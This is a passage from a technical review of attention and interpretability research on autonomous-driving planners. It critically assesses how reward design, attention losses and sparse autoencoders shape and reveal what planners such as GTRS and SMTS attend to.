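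*The Constant Eye* goes too far in also claiming that freezing prevents the planner from exploiting visual shortcuts, which are cues that predict the right action in the training data without being the reason for it. Freezing stops the encoder from developing new detectors for such cues. But if its features already distinguish a patch of roadside grass that happens to predict the steering in the training data, the layers that are still learning can give the grass weight.

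## Does changing the training signal change what the network attends to?

Changing the training signal usually changes what the network attends to, but the strength of the evidence depends on the kind of change. A training term that directly favours a certain attention map almost inevitably produces such maps. Attention also shifted a lot when only the reward for driving changed, but the comparison used one trained network per reward, so part of the shift may be chance. Most methods that shape attention also improved driving in simulators, though few experiments separate the effect of attention from that of additional labels.

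### One architecture, three rewards

Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Conditioned Attention*, compared three driving agents that learned by reinforcement learning from the same recorded Waymo traffic scenes. They set aside the dispute over whether attention explains decisions and asked only whether the reward changes it. The three rewards build on each other:

basic = −collision − off-road − red light

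minimal = basic − 0.2 × off-route + 0.2 × progress

complete = minimal + 0.2 × comfort − 0.1 × speeding − 0.2 × max(0, 1 − TTC / 1.5 s)

Each word equals 1 if its condition holds at that time step and 0 if not. TTC (time to collision) is the estimated number of seconds until the car hits another road user if nobody changes speed. At a TTC of 0.75 seconds, the last term subtracts 0.1.

The agents receive 280 tokens from the simulator instead of camera images: 200 for points on the road, 40 for the eight nearest road users at five moments each, 25 for five traffic lights at five moments each, 10 for waypoints of the planned route and 5 for the car itself. They are therefore not end-to-end driving networks in the strict sense, and they did not have to learn to detect a car or a lane. The results concern how a network distributes attention among objects that the simulator has already identified.

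Benabdelouahad and colleagues averaged the weights of the first attention layer over all its heads and queries, then added them up by category:

| Tokens | Even share | Basic | Minimal | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route waypoints | 3.6% | 7.1% | 33.5% | 16.4% |
| Road points | 71.4% | 63.2% | 42.7% | 52.1% |
| All others | 25.0% | 29.7% | 23.8% | 31.5% |

The even share is what a category would receive if every token had the same weight. The jump from 7.1% to 33.5% fits the idea that an agent attends more to the route when it is rewarded for following it. But the basic agent already gave the waypoints about twice their even share, so the paper overstates the case in calling them nearly irrelevant to that agent.

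The basic agent's figures are also the least certain. They come from three scenarios with 157 time steps in total, and the agent crashed in two of the three. The other agents drove 50 scenarios each. In one scenario that all three agents drove, the road points received 47.6% of the basic agent's attention and 40.2% of the minimal agent's. This gap of 7.4 percentage points is much smaller than the 20.5 in the table, so the choice of scenarios may explain much of the gap in the table.

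### Why did the route's share fall again?

According to the paper, attention to the route varies with the navigation content of the reward. This can't explain the drop from 33.5% to 16.4%, because the minimal and complete rewards contain the same navigation terms.

Attention weights sum to one, so the route's share can fall simply because other shares rise. Benabdelouahad and colleagues suggest that the time-to-collision penalty redirected attention to traffic and the road. However, of the 17.1 percentage points the route lost, other road users gained only 1.4 (from 4.2% to 5.6%). The road points gained 9.4, and the car itself and the traffic lights together gained the remaining 6.3. The comfort and speeding terms depend on the car's own motion, so they may also have contributed, but the complete reward added all three terms at once. Adding them one at a time would separate their effects.

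The reported halving of attention to the route could also be due to chance. The paper gives driving accuracy averaged over three random seeds per reward (96.7%, 97.3% and 97.4%), but it compares the attention of only one network per reward. These three networks all started from seed 42, but a shared seed doesn't remove chance from the comparison, because different rewards lead to different weight updates and the networks soon drive through different situations. If attention to the route ranged from 15% to 35% across several networks trained with the minimal reward, the halving would be weak evidence that the reward had an effect. Measuring that range would require training more networks with the minimal reward.

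### Attention to other road users when a collision is near

Benabdelouahad and colleagues also examined whether attention to other road users rises with danger. They defined risk as 1 − TTC / 3 s, limited to values between 0 and 1, and calculated its rank correlation with attention separately for each scenario. Pooling the time steps of all scenarios can hide such a relationship. For example:

| Scenario | Risk | Attention to other road users |
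|---|---|---|
| Quiet street | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 6%, 7%, 8% |
| Busy junction | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 2%, 3%, 4% |

Within each scenario, attention rises with risk (correlation +1). When all six pairs are pooled, the correlation is −0.54, because the junction has higher risk but lower attention overall.

For the complete agent, the average within-scenario correlation was +0.291, with a 95% confidence interval from +0.125 to +0.442. The pooled correlation was only +0.088. To average the correlations, the team used the Fisher transform, which stretches values near −1 and +1:

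average correlation = tanh(mean of arctanh(correlation in each scenario))

The two results aren't directly comparable because the pooled figure covers all 50 scenarios, while the average covers only the 31 in which risk varied substantially. Still, measuring within scenarios is the better choice for this question. The number of nearby road users doesn't explain the result either, since controlling for it lowered a correlation only from +0.262 to +0.247.

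However, this correlation is weak evidence about the effect of the reward, because all three agents showed it in the scenario they all drove. It was +0.77 for the complete agent, +0.76 for the minimal agent and +0.99 for the basic agent. All three rewards penalise collisions, which may be enough to produce the correlation.

The paper's evidence for a difference is that the complete agent gave other road users more attention than the minimal agent during low-risk periods in 16 of 26 scenarios. The paper calls this a "vigilance prior". A fair coin gives at least 16 heads in 26 tosses about one time in six, so this count is weak evidence. The reported average gap of 151% leaves out the ten scenarios where the gap was absent or reversed. It also includes one gap of 564%, where the minimal agent gave other road users 0.6% of its attention and the complete agent gave them 4.2%.

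In five other comparisons, attention to road users rose with risk for the complete agent and fell for the minimal one. The paper attributes this to the reward alone, but the agents drove differently, so they soon faced different traffic. Their inputs should match only at the first step, which follows one second of replayed driving. Comparing attention at that step across all 50 scenarios would remove this problem.

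### A separate attention layer for each command

An older steering network, described in *Explaining Autonomous Driving by Learning End-to-End Visual Attention* (Cultrera, Seidenari and colleagues, 2020), can be used to compare attention on identical images. It has a separate attention layer and separate steering layers for each of four route commands (follow the lane, go straight, turn left, turn right). The commands share five convolutional layers like PilotNet's. During training, the steering error on each frame adjusts only the shared layers and the layers for that frame's command, so the turn-left attention layer learns only from turn-left frames.

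The network divides the image into 48 overlapping boxes of different sizes. Each attention layer weights these boxes, and the network adds up their weighted features to predict the steering. In the published examples, the layer for right turns mostly favours the lower right of the image, where the pavement curves round the corner. The layer for left turns favours the upper left, where the car has to cross the road. The layer for going straight covers both sides of the lane.

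Each set of examples shows the same scene under all four commands, so differences between scenes can't explain these patterns, although they could explain the camera shifts in VLG-Drive. But there are only a few examples, and Cultrera and colleagues did not cover any boxes to see whether the steering changed.

The network completed 84% of the test drives in the CARLA simulator, compared with 69% for a version without attention. That version also used the whole image instead of the boxes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention. In a smaller test, retraining without the 32 smallest boxes lowered the success rate by only 2.5 points on average, although those boxes provide most of the detail in the attention maps. Removing the eight medium boxes lowered it by 7 points.

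### Training attention to match a mask

Porres, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models*, told the network directly where its attention should go. They used CIL++, a driving network with three cameras and a transformer, which learns from an expert driving program. For each training image, the CARLA simulator supplied a mask marking vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights, signs, lane markings and road borders within 20 or 40 metres. The team scaled each mask so that its values sum to one and added a term to the training error:

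attention loss = Σ M × log(M / A)

M is the mask's value for an image region, A is that region's attention weight, and the sum runs over all regions. If the mask covers two of four regions equally and attention is spread evenly across all four, the loss is 2 × 0.5 × log(0.5 / 0.25), or about 0.69. The loss falls to zero when each marked region receives half of the attention. The car doesn't need the mask while driving.

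The method helped most when training data was scarce. With four hours of driving data, the success rate in an unfamiliar town rose from 16% to 65%. With 55 hours of more varied data and a different test town, it rose only from 70% to 73%. But the infraction score, which is 1 for a drive without violations, improved from 0.51 to 0.70.

Since the masks contain information that CIL++ normally lacks, some of the gain may come from the additional labels. Porres and colleagues partly tested this by using masks in other ways, with 14 hours of training data:

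| Use of the masks | Success rate | With noisy masks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | – |
| Added to the image as a fourth channel | 42% | 35% |
| Multiplied with the image | 66% | 66% |
| Attention loss | 79% | 71% |

Supplying the mask as another input didn't help. Multiplying the image by the mask, which blacks out everything unmarked, gained 25 points, compared with 38 for the attention loss. Much of the benefit may therefore come from getting the network to ignore the unmarked parts of the image, whether through the loss or by blacking them out.

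The attention loss's advantage over multiplication is uncertain. Success rates varied by 13 and 9 points between three repeats of the driving test. The attention loss also used exact masks from the simulator, while the other two methods relied on masks that a second network predicted during the drive. A further control would be to train CIL++ to predict the masks as a side task, without constraining its attention. That version would learn from the same labels, so any remaining advantage of the attention loss would be easier to credit to attention.

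After training with the attention loss, the attention maps clearly outline cars, pedestrians and lane markings. The loss trains the network to attend to these objects, so the maps no longer show which cues it would have chosen by itself. The mask also treats a pedestrian walking away from the road like one about to cross it. In one example, CIL++ braked correctly for a pedestrian with and without the attention loss, although its map was unreadable without the loss. A network can evidently respond to the right object without producing a map that people can interpret.

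A readable attention map also doesn't guarantee that the network relies on the marked objects. Porres and colleagues applied the loss only to the attention in the last of four layers, averaged over that layer's heads and queries. As in PlanT, earlier layers may already have moved information about a car to other positions.

### Attention training without object masks

Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Visual Autonomous Parking via Control-Aided Attention*, derived the target for attention from the network itself. Their network combines the images from six cameras into a grid of features showing the car park from above. An attention module predicts one number A for each cell and multiplies the cell's features by it. The added training term is

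attention loss = Σ |A − slope of the control output with respect to the cell's features|

The module learns to predict a gradient saliency map and to use it while parking. If the gradient is 0.3 at a cell beside the parking space and 0.01 at a distant one, those values are the targets for A at the two cells.

Ordinary training also sends gradients back to the features. With a squared error, these gradients are proportional to both the prediction error and the slope, so they vanish when the prediction is correct, even if it depends strongly on that cell. The slope doesn't vanish in that case, so the attention module still receives a target.

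This study has the clearest control for the effect of the attention signal. The network parked successfully in 81.0% of trials without an attention module, 82.4% with a standard module that learned only through the ordinary training errors, and 87.5% with the control-aided module. All three versions also trained on labels for objects and distances, so additional labels can't explain the difference, and the result for the standard module shows that an extra attention layer alone improves parking only slightly. The 5-point gain over the standard module is modest, given standard deviations of about 4 points. Control-aided attention also raised success in two simpler versions of the network, from 74.0% to 81.1% and from 76.0% to 80.2%.

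However, the slope describes what the network is sensitive to, which may not be what it should use. If a shadow affects the steering, the target trains the attention module to emphasise the shadow. The ordinary training errors can correct this only if the shadow leads to errors on the training data. The tests took place in a simulated car park without moving traffic, so they don't show whether the method would help a car respond to pedestrians.

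*Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* uses a different signal, which rewards feature maps for responding to different places. It first turns each feature map into positive values that sum to one, then scales the map by its average activation relative to the most active map. The added term is

diversity loss = −Σ over positions (largest value among the feature maps at that position)

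Suppose there are two equally active maps, each with two positions. If both maps have the values 0.9 and 0.1, in that order, the larger values at each position add up to 1.0 and the loss is −1.0. If one map has 0.9 on the left and the other has 0.9 on the right, the sum is 1.8 and the loss is −1.8, so training favours the second arrangement.

The term needs no labels, so the 10% improvement in driving score mentioned earlier didn't require extra information about the scenes. But the term doesn't depend on which places matter for driving, so two maps that respond to two different trees satisfy it as well as one map for a cyclist and one for a traffic light. Any preference for the cyclist and traffic light has to come from the other training terms, which compare the network's actions and path with an expert's. The improvement may also come from less redundant features in general, whether or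 not the network attends to better regions.

### Driver gaze and objects chosen by a person

Recordings of where drivers look could serve as training data for attention. In *Focus Drive*, Liu, Ke and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to predict these recordings. Its predicted gaze maps correlated with the recorded ones at 0.64 in normal driving, 0.67 in safety-critical scenes and 0.52 in accident scenes, higher than those of the other methods they compared.

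Their planner learned from objects that one annotator had selected in 13.1% of the training scenes, not from gaze. In such a scene, the planner first describes the object and points to one of 2,040 image patches. It then writes a short plan, such as slowing down and going straight, and finally the path. Pointing to a patch also feeds its visual features back into the model, so they can influence the plan.

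Liu and colleagues tested the planner on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores four-second paths out of 100, using recorded scenes in which the surrounding traffic doesn't react to the planned path. The table shows results before a final stage of reinforcement learning. "Warm-up" means earlier training on descriptions and locations of many other objects.

| What the planner writes before the path | Without warm-up | With warm-up |
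|---|---|---|
| Text reasoning, no selected object | 87.6 | – |
| Selected object, location as text coordinates | 88.2 | 88.3 |
| Selected object, patch number without visual features | – | 88.6 |
| Selected object, patch with visual features | 88.6 | 88.9 |

The full method scored 1.3 points higher than text reasoning, and 0.9 points higher after reinforcement learning. Text coordinates alone produced almost half of the 1.3-point gain, so the selected objects and the changed format of the reasoning help even without patch references. Adding the visual features to the patch number added only 0.3 points, and the table doesn't show how much results varied between training runs.

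The labels may also have given the planner information beyond where to look. For most of them, an AI model proposed the objects using the driver's recorded future path, so the choice of object could depend on what the driver did next. In 89% of the scenes with a selected object, the plan involved slowing down. The planner could therefore have learned to brake whenever an object was selected, regardless of where it was. Moving the labels to random patches in the same scenes and retraining would show how much of the gain depends on labelling the right object.

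## Which features can be found inside today's planners?

Researchers have found units inside recent planners that respond to cars ahead, yellow road markings, traffic lights and the route command. They used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), second networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few units. Amplifying or removing such units changes the planned path, but it is much less certain that the names people give the units describe what they respond to. In one experiment, removing three units raised a planner's driving score from 0.496 to 0.593, but the researchers did not report what those units respond to.

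### Why one number can mix several meanings

A transformer planner passes information from layer to layer as lists of a few hundred numbers. A single number usually varies with several unrelated things, so it can't be read as a signal for just one of them, such as "car ahead" or "red light". *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes the same problem in networks that control robots and attributes it to superposition.

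Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has numbers. It does this by giving each feature its own direction, which is a particular combination of the numbers. Suppose a layer has only two numbers and represents three features:

car ahead = (1, 0)

red light = (−0.5, 0.87)

yellow marking = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first number is −0.5 for both a red light and a yellow marking, so telling them apart also requires the second number. This works as long as only one feature is present. If both appear at once, their second numbers cancel and the sum is (−1, 0). Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together.

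### What a TopK sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE tries to find such directions without labels. The planner's weights stay fixed, and the SAE processes one list of activations, x, at a time:

1. The encoder multiplies x by a matrix of learned weights. This gives one number for each SAE unit, which measures how well x matches that unit's pattern.
2. The TopK step keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. A ReLU then removes any negative ones. The result is the code, z.
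3. The decoder multiplies each unit's learned direction by its value in the code and adds up the results, giving the reconstruction x̂.

In symbols:

z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc x, k))

x̂ = W_dec z

loss = average of ‖x − x̂‖²

Suppose training has found the three directions above and k is 1. For a red light, the match is −0.5 with "car ahead", 1 with "red light" and −0.5 with "yellow marking". The SAE keeps only the 1, and the decoder returns the original activations, (−0.5, 0.87). Someone inspecting the code sees one active unit, the one for "red light", instead of two numbers that mix three meanings.

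Older SAEs add λ times the sum of the code's absolute values to the loss instead of fixing k. A larger λ leaves fewer units active.

The reconstruction loss does not adjust a unit that is never among the k largest, so the unit can stay unused permanently. Researchers call such units dead and add a second term to the loss to revive them. One version of this term trains the dead units to reconstruct what the active units missed, and another raises the dead units' matches before the TopK step.

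The loss rewards accurate reconstruction with few active units, whether or not people can name those units. Researchers hope that the sparsest description of the activations uses the same features as the planner, but training doesn't guarantee this.

### The three planners and their SAEs

Franz Motzkus and Sebastian Bernhard examined two planners, GTRS and iPad, in *Driving the Wrong Way* (July 2026). Both planners score many candidate paths. GTRS has a separate output, or head, for each part of the score, such as progress or traffic-light compliance, while iPad focuses on the overall score. Motzkus and Bernhard trained SAEs on the activations just before the scoring layers, where the planner has one list of numbers for each candidate path.

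In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) built a planner, SMTS, to study. It uses one front camera and a frozen, pretrained image encoder. A single query starts from the route command and the car's last four seconds of motion, then collects image information in four transformer blocks. From the final query, SMTS generates 50 five-second paths, predicts each path's error and selects the path with the lowest. The researchers trained an SAE on the query after each block and mostly analysed the last one.

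Motzkus and Bernhard wrote that they knew of no other method for finding concepts in the internal layers of end-to-end driving models. In October 2026, Gagvani and colleagues also described themselves as the first to apply SAEs to such models, but Motzkus and Bernhard have the better claim because their paper is earlier. Before either paper, Taş and Wagner had used SAEs in a neighbouring field, on transformers that forecast the motion of road users (*Words in Motion*, 2024). They took the difference between a network's activations for opposite kinds of motion and used an SAE to refine it into a direction that steers the forecast.

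The SMTS autoencoder has 384 units, the same as the number of values in the layer it is trained on, and 24 are active at a time. The usual argument for SAEs is that they have more units than the layer has values, which leaves room for every feature in superposition. If this layer represents more than 384 features, some units must mix meanings or the autoencoder must miss some features.

Motzkus and Bernhard tried SAEs with up to 1,024 units on GTRS but chose 256, with 64 active at a time. The larger SAEs spread information about ego status over more units, and the team worried that these SAEs would memorise particular drives. NAVSIM, the benchmark they used, contains many frames from the same drive and sometimes the same place on different dates. A unit that seems to detect left turns might therefore be detecting only one particular junction.

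Research on robots supports this worry. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn images and a written instruction into robot movements. The large majority of the units they extracted corresponded to memorised sequences from specific training demonstrations, although some were general. Fine-tuning on small data sets increased memorisation.

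### How a unit gets its name

The simplest way to name a unit is to find the scenes that activate it most and look for what they have in common. If the ten strongest scenes all show a car in front, the unit is labelled "car ahead". But those scenes may also share a queue at a traffic light, wet asphalt or the same street, and the method leaves out scenes that activate the unit only moderately. Motzkus and Bernhard also grouped units that tend to be active in the same scenes and named each group.

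Motzkus and Bernhard used a second method, concept relevance propagation, to trace a unit's contribution back to the camera image. It extends the layer-wise relevance propagation described earlier. It starts from the selected path's score and divides it among the SAE units by the same proportional rule. If two units contribute 0.6 and 0.3 to a score of 0.9, those are their relevances. To explain the first unit, the method sets the second unit's 0.3 to zero and passes only the 0.6 back to the pixels. The resulting map shows where in the image the first unit's information came from.

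Motzkus and Bernhard warn that these maps can be misleading. A unit may respond to the weather, the overall layout or the car's speed, none of which has a clear place in the image. Some units respond to everything except a certain object. In GTRS, the convolutional layers also add high relevance near the centre of the image, which can hide the unit's own pattern.

Researchers can get stronger evidence by editing the input. They can remove a camera or repaint a traffic light, leave everything else unchanged, and measure which units respond. Even then, the units may be responding to a side effect of the edit.

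Researchers can test a feature's proposed name on new scenes, whichever method suggested it. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, did this for OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm. They had a vision-language model describe what the arm was doing when a unit's activation rose, then checked how well the description predicted the unit's activation in clips not used to write it. They measured this with AUROC, the chance of ranking a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

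Across 12 unit-task pairs, the descriptions had a mean AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.58 for descriptions shuffled among the clips' units. Unit 850's description, an open gripper approaching a moka pot, sounded as reasonable as the others but scored only 0.42. Motzkus and Bernhard report no comparable test for the names of their units.

Researchers can also choose the concept first. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) used linear probes, simple classifiers trained to find a direction that separates two labelled states, such as an object facing left or right, and then shifted the model's activations along that direction. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) favours features specified in advance because researchers can check them against known answers. But a probe can't reveal a feature that nobody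 has labelled.

### Cars ahead and yellow markings in GTRS

Motzkus and Bernhard found several units in the planner GTRS that respond to a car in front. The units differ in how sensitive they are to the car's distance, type and colour. Colour matters little for planning, so either GTRS keeps information it doesn't need, or some of these units respond to particular cars in the recordings.

In one scene, GTRS selects a path straight on, with a car ahead and a left turn available. Its input combines images from two moments side by side. Units 191 and 170 both respond to the car ahead, but their relevance maps highlight it at different moments. Unit 162 responds to yellow road markings at left turns, which helps GTRS represent the possibility of turning left. It is strongly active in this scene but has negative relevance for the selected path, which makes sense because its activity favours turning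 left. A unit's activation therefore doesn't show whether it supports the selected path.

To connect units to the scoring heads, Motzkus and Bernhard first used gradients to find promising units, then replaced each one's activation with its average over the data set:

effect of a unit on a head = average of |head's output − head's output after the replacement|

If a head's score changes from 0.95 to 0.90 in one scene and from 0.80 to 0.83 in another, the effect is 0.04, the average of the absolute changes. This figure does not show whether the score rose or fell.

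The "car ahead" units influenced every scoring head. Their effect on progress makes sense because a slow car limits how far the planner's own car can go. For paths likely to hit the car in front, the same units had a much stronger influence on the two collision heads. This supports their name better than example scenes do, because a unit that represents a car ahead should matter most for a path that runs into it.

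The team's diagram may make some links look more important than they are. It includes any link whose effect exceeds a set fraction of the strongest effect on the same head, so every head has at least one link, even if all the effects on that head are small.

One "car ahead" unit, number 58, influenced the head for traffic-light compliance. Motzkus and Bernhard concluded that GTRS had learned a correlation in the data between a car close in front and the presence of a junction or traffic light. If so, GTRS may score compliance based partly on the traffic instead of the light.

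But unit 58's name could be incomplete. If many of its strongest scenes show cars queuing at red lights, the unit may respond partly to the lights, and its influence on the traffic-light score would then make sense. The replacement experiment shows that the unit affects the score, but not what information the unit carries. Removing only the car from some images and only the light from others would help to separate the two explanations.

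Traffic-light compliance is also hard to study with high-scoring scenes. GTRS gives the maximum score when there is no traffic light, so a high score can mean that the car would stop correctly or has nothing to stop for. For such rules, Motzkus and Bernhard recommend examining the lowest-scoring paths. They also suggest that future planners predict violations directly, so that strong activity would correspond to evidence in the scene.

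### iPad's unused rear camera

When Motzkus and Bernhard removed the rear-camera image from the input to the iPad planner, the activations of the SAE units stayed the same. They also found no measurable gradient from the planner's output to that camera. This is one of their most convincing results because it combines an intervention with a gradient measurement and doesn't depend on naming any unit.

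Their explanation is that iPad could do well on the training data without the rear camera. They suspect the same could be true of other planners trained on NAVSIM, but did not test this. A planner that ignores the rear camera could miss a fast car coming up from behind before a lane change.

However, a camera that training had only made unimportant would usually still leave a small gradient. A useful check is whether information from the rear camera can reach iPad's scoring layers at all. If it can't, the planner's architecture is the cause, and more varied training data wouldn't help.

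### Removing three units from GTRS

Motzkus and Bernhard then set units 59, 71 and 177 in the GTRS autoencoder to zero in every scene. The planner scored its candidate paths from the altered reconstruction, without retraining. The table gives the results on NAVSIM, where 1 is the best score.

| Measure | With SAE | Three units removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score (EPDMS) | 0.496 | 0.593 | +0.096 |
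| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 | −0.100 |
| Staying in the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 | +0.130 |
| Driving in the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 | +0.070 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 | +0.054 |
| Sufficient time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 | +0.066 |
| Traffic-light compliance | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.000 |

GTRS scored 0.524 without an SAE, so the modified planner beat the original by 0.069. It did so by driving more cautiously. It had fewer collisions and left the drivable area less often, but its progress fell by about 16%. Whether this is an improvement depends partly on how much weight a score gives to progress.

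The experiment shows that the three units together affect driving, but not that they represent a mistaken idea about the road. Motzkus and Bernhard chose unit 177 because it had a negative influence on several scoring heads, and units 59 and 71 because they were closely correlated with it and had strong effects. But a unit that lowers scores may be working correctly. A pedestrian detector, for example, should lower the score of any path that leads towards a pedestrian.

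The team also doesn't report whether they chose the units on the same scenes they used for scoring. If so, the improvement may partly reflect peculiarities of those scenes. Choosing the units on one set of drives and measuring the score on another would show whether the improvement extends to new drives.

Replacing the original activations with an SAE's reconstruction also changes the score, even with every unit kept. The table shows this change for the TopK autoencoders that Motzkus and Bernhard tried. Explained variance, 1 − Var(x − x̂) / Var(x), is the share of the variation in the original activations x that the reconstruction x̂ preserves.

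| SAE units | Active at a time | Explained variance | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No SAE | – | – | 0.524 |
| 64 | 16 | 96.5% | 0.485 |
| 128 | 32 | 98.1% | 0.418 |
| 256 (chosen) | 64 | 99.5% | 0.497 |
| 1,024 | 64 | 99.0% | 0.510 |
| 1,024 | 128 | 99.2% | 0.552 |

The SAE with 128 units preserved 98.1% of the variation but lowered the driving score by 0.106. The largest SAE in the last row raised it by 0.028, even though no one had looked for harmful units. Small reconstruction errors can evidently change the driving score a lot, perhaps because a slight change in the path scores is enough to make the planner choose a different path.

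The gain from removing three units is as large as some of these accidental changes. Removing many random sets of three similarly active units would show how unusual a gain of 0.096 is, but the paper doesn't report such a control. The paper describes the result as better closed-loop behaviour, although its introduction lists NAVSIM as an open-loop benchmark. Choosing more cautious paths in recorded scenes may not lead to safer driving when other cars react.

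### Route command and speed in SMTS

Gagvani and colleagues looked for groups of SAE units that are active in the same scenes. They discarded units active in fewer than 0.5% or more than 50% of the 106,360 validation scenes, which left 258 of the 384. They then linked any two units whose on-off patterns had a correlation of at least 0.35. This produced four clusters:

| Units in cluster | Typical scene |
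|---|---|
| 64 | Slow or stopped, route straight ahead |
| 36 | Slow, turning left |
| 34 | Fast, route straight ahead |
| 27 | Slow, turning right |

The team assigned each scene to the cluster with the highest average activation. That cluster matched the route command in 98.3% of scenes (99.8% for going straight, 92.9% for left turns and 86.4% for right turns). A different clustering method put 94.3% of the units in the same groups.

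The match is less impressive than it sounds because SMTS receives the route command as an input. The query starts from the command and the car's past motion, so at least one of them would be expected to leave a trace. Speed, which separates the two clusters for driving straight on, is also an input. The clusters show that an SAE can recover information given to the planner, which is a useful check of the method, but they don't show that SMTS learned to recognise turns from the road.

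Straight-on scenes must also make up roughly 77% to 90% of the total, given the three accuracies and the overall figure, so a rule that always answered "straight" would be right that often. The accuracies for left and right turns are therefore more informative than the 98.3%.

To measure how much the image matters, Gagvani and colleagues ran each of 9,000 images with three route commands and two past motions, one stopped and one at a steady 6 m/s. They then divided the variation in the SAE codes among the inputs and their interactions. An interaction means that the effect of one input depends on another. Suppose a unit responds to a turn marking only when the command is "left":

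| | Command left | Command straight |
|---|---|---|
| Marking visible | 4 | 0 |
| No marking | 0 | 0 |

The average is 1, and the squared distances from it add up to 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12. The image alone, the command alone and their interaction each account for 4 of this total.

In SMTS, the image affected the codes, but most of the measured variance came from the route command and the car's past motion, which together accounted for 67% without the image. The image alone accounted for 14.3%, and its interactions with the other inputs for a further 18.5%.

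These percentages depend on the test conditions. The test paired every image equally often with each command, although in real scenes the command is usually to go straight. Some combinations also made little sense, such as a stopped car's history with an image from a moving car. The percentages measure variance rather than importance, so a red light may account for very little variation across a data set and still determine whether the car stops.

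### Editing traffic lights and adding stop signs

Image edits give more direct evidence about what SMTS recognises. For each of 1,000 scenes, Gagvani and colleagues ran an object detector and passed its results to a vision-language model, which proposed at most one edit from a fixed list. A diffusion model, a type of image generator, then made the edit, while the route command and past motion stayed the same. This produced 615 edited images, including 193 with lights changed from green to red, 145 with added pedestrians, 95 with lights changed from red to green and 46 with added stop signs.

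In one example, changing a green light to red strongly shifted a few SAE units and changed the selected path from driving forward to a full stop. In another, adding a stop sign shifted a different set of units and shortened the path. Since the other inputs stayed fixed, the image edits must have caused the changes in the units and the path.

But the image editor sometimes changed more than the intended object. In one failed edit, it placed a stop sign oddly, warped the scene and deleted parked cars. In another, it produced a clear stop sign, but the path became only slightly shorter. Gagvani and colleagues published several such failures but didn't report how often an edit changed the path. They also didn't describe any control edits, such as adding a bench or a shop sign of the same size, which would show how strongly the units respond to any alteration.

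### Steering single units

Steering means changing a unit's activation, decoding the altered code, and running the rest of the planner. Gagvani and colleagues amplified units in small steps:

new activation = max(0, old activation + α × s)

Here s is a typical step size for that unit, and α was 0, 0.5, 1 or 2. They tested each unit in the 64 scenes where it was naturally most active. The strongest amplification of unit 137 increased braking in all 64 scenes, by an average of 0.72 standard deviations. Unit 326 had a similarly consistent effect on the car's sideways position. These two units were the best of 340, selected on the same scenes that supplied their scores, so their effects may be somewhat smaller in new scenes.

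Unit 137 belongs to the cluster for driving straight at high speed. Amplifying it makes the car brake, though someone naming the unit from those scenes might have expected the car to speed up. The unit may respond to something that calls for braking at high speed.

Gagvani and colleagues also compared the effects of the edits with those of steering the units. If adding a red light increases a unit's activation, amplifying that unit should make the car brake more. They tested this for the units that responded most to green-to-red changes, added stop signs and added pedestrians. A unit's response and its effect on braking matched in direction in 61% of cases, and the correlation between the size of the response and the effect on braking was r = 0.172.

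Chance alone would give 50% agreement, and with a correlation of 0.172, a unit's response to the edits accounts for only about 3% of the variation in its braking effect. This is weak evidence that the units that detect a red light also make the car stop. The stopping response may depend on many units acting together, or some units may respond to side effects of the edits. Gagvani and colleagues acknowledge that some visually responsive units "do not translate cleanly into braking behavior".

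The same difficulty appeared when they compared the effects of steering units with the units' activity in unedited scenes. Across 270 units, they checked whether a unit that is usually active during braking also increases braking when amplified. The direction agreed for 57% of the units. For path curvature it agreed for only 40%, which is worse than chance. For sideways position it agreed for 60%, but the correlation was 0.686, which suggests that activity in the scenes predicts the effect better for units with strong effects.

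All these tests were open-loop, so the effect of steering a unit in a moving car remains unknown.

### Does the sparse code improve the planner?

Gagvani and colleagues also tested whether the SAE is useful beyond explaining the planner. They trained a small adapter that takes the SAE code, a candidate path and the path's original score, and predicts the scorer's error for that path. Adding the predicted error corrects the score and may lead to a better choice among the same 50 paths.

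| Information given to the adapter | Reduction in path error | Average rank of chosen path |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | – | 16.7 |
| Original activations | 2.74% | 16.2 |
| Untrained encoder, trained with the adapter | 2.86% | 16.1 |
| SAE code | 3.44% | 15.6 |

Using the original activations without the SAE gave 80% of the gain. SMTS had an average error of 1.40 metres, so the full improvement is about 5 centimetres, and the SAE's advantage over the original activations is about 1 centimetre. Gagvani and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between training runs, so the three adapters could rank differently if retrained.

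The encoder computes the SAE code from the original activations, so the code can't contain information about the scene that the activations lack. At best, it makes that information easier for a small adapter to use. Rogers and colleagues found almost no such benefit when they used OpenVLA's activations to predict whether the robot would fail. Over all test frames, the AUROC was 0.80 for the original activations and 0.81 for the SAE codes.

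A planner's ordinary inputs and outputs may be enough for some purposes, such as predicting large errors. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tried to predict when the planner VAD would produce a path with an average error above 2 metres. A monitor that used 512 of the planner's internal numbers reached an AUROC of 0.868. Another reached 0.924 using only 24 numbers, which described the car's own state, the driving command and the planned path. Adding the internal numbers to these produced no clear improvement.

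The second monitor had an advantage because the error is calculated from the planned path. Advani and colleagues therefore repeated the test for failures such as coming too close to other road users or touching the road boundary, which depend on information missing from the 24 numbers. The internal activations still didn't measurably improve the predictions. They did not test SAE codes. Predicting a failure is also different from explaining it. A monitor based on speed and path shape can warn that a plan is probably bad, but it can't show whether the planner failed to detect a red light or detected it and gave it too little weight.

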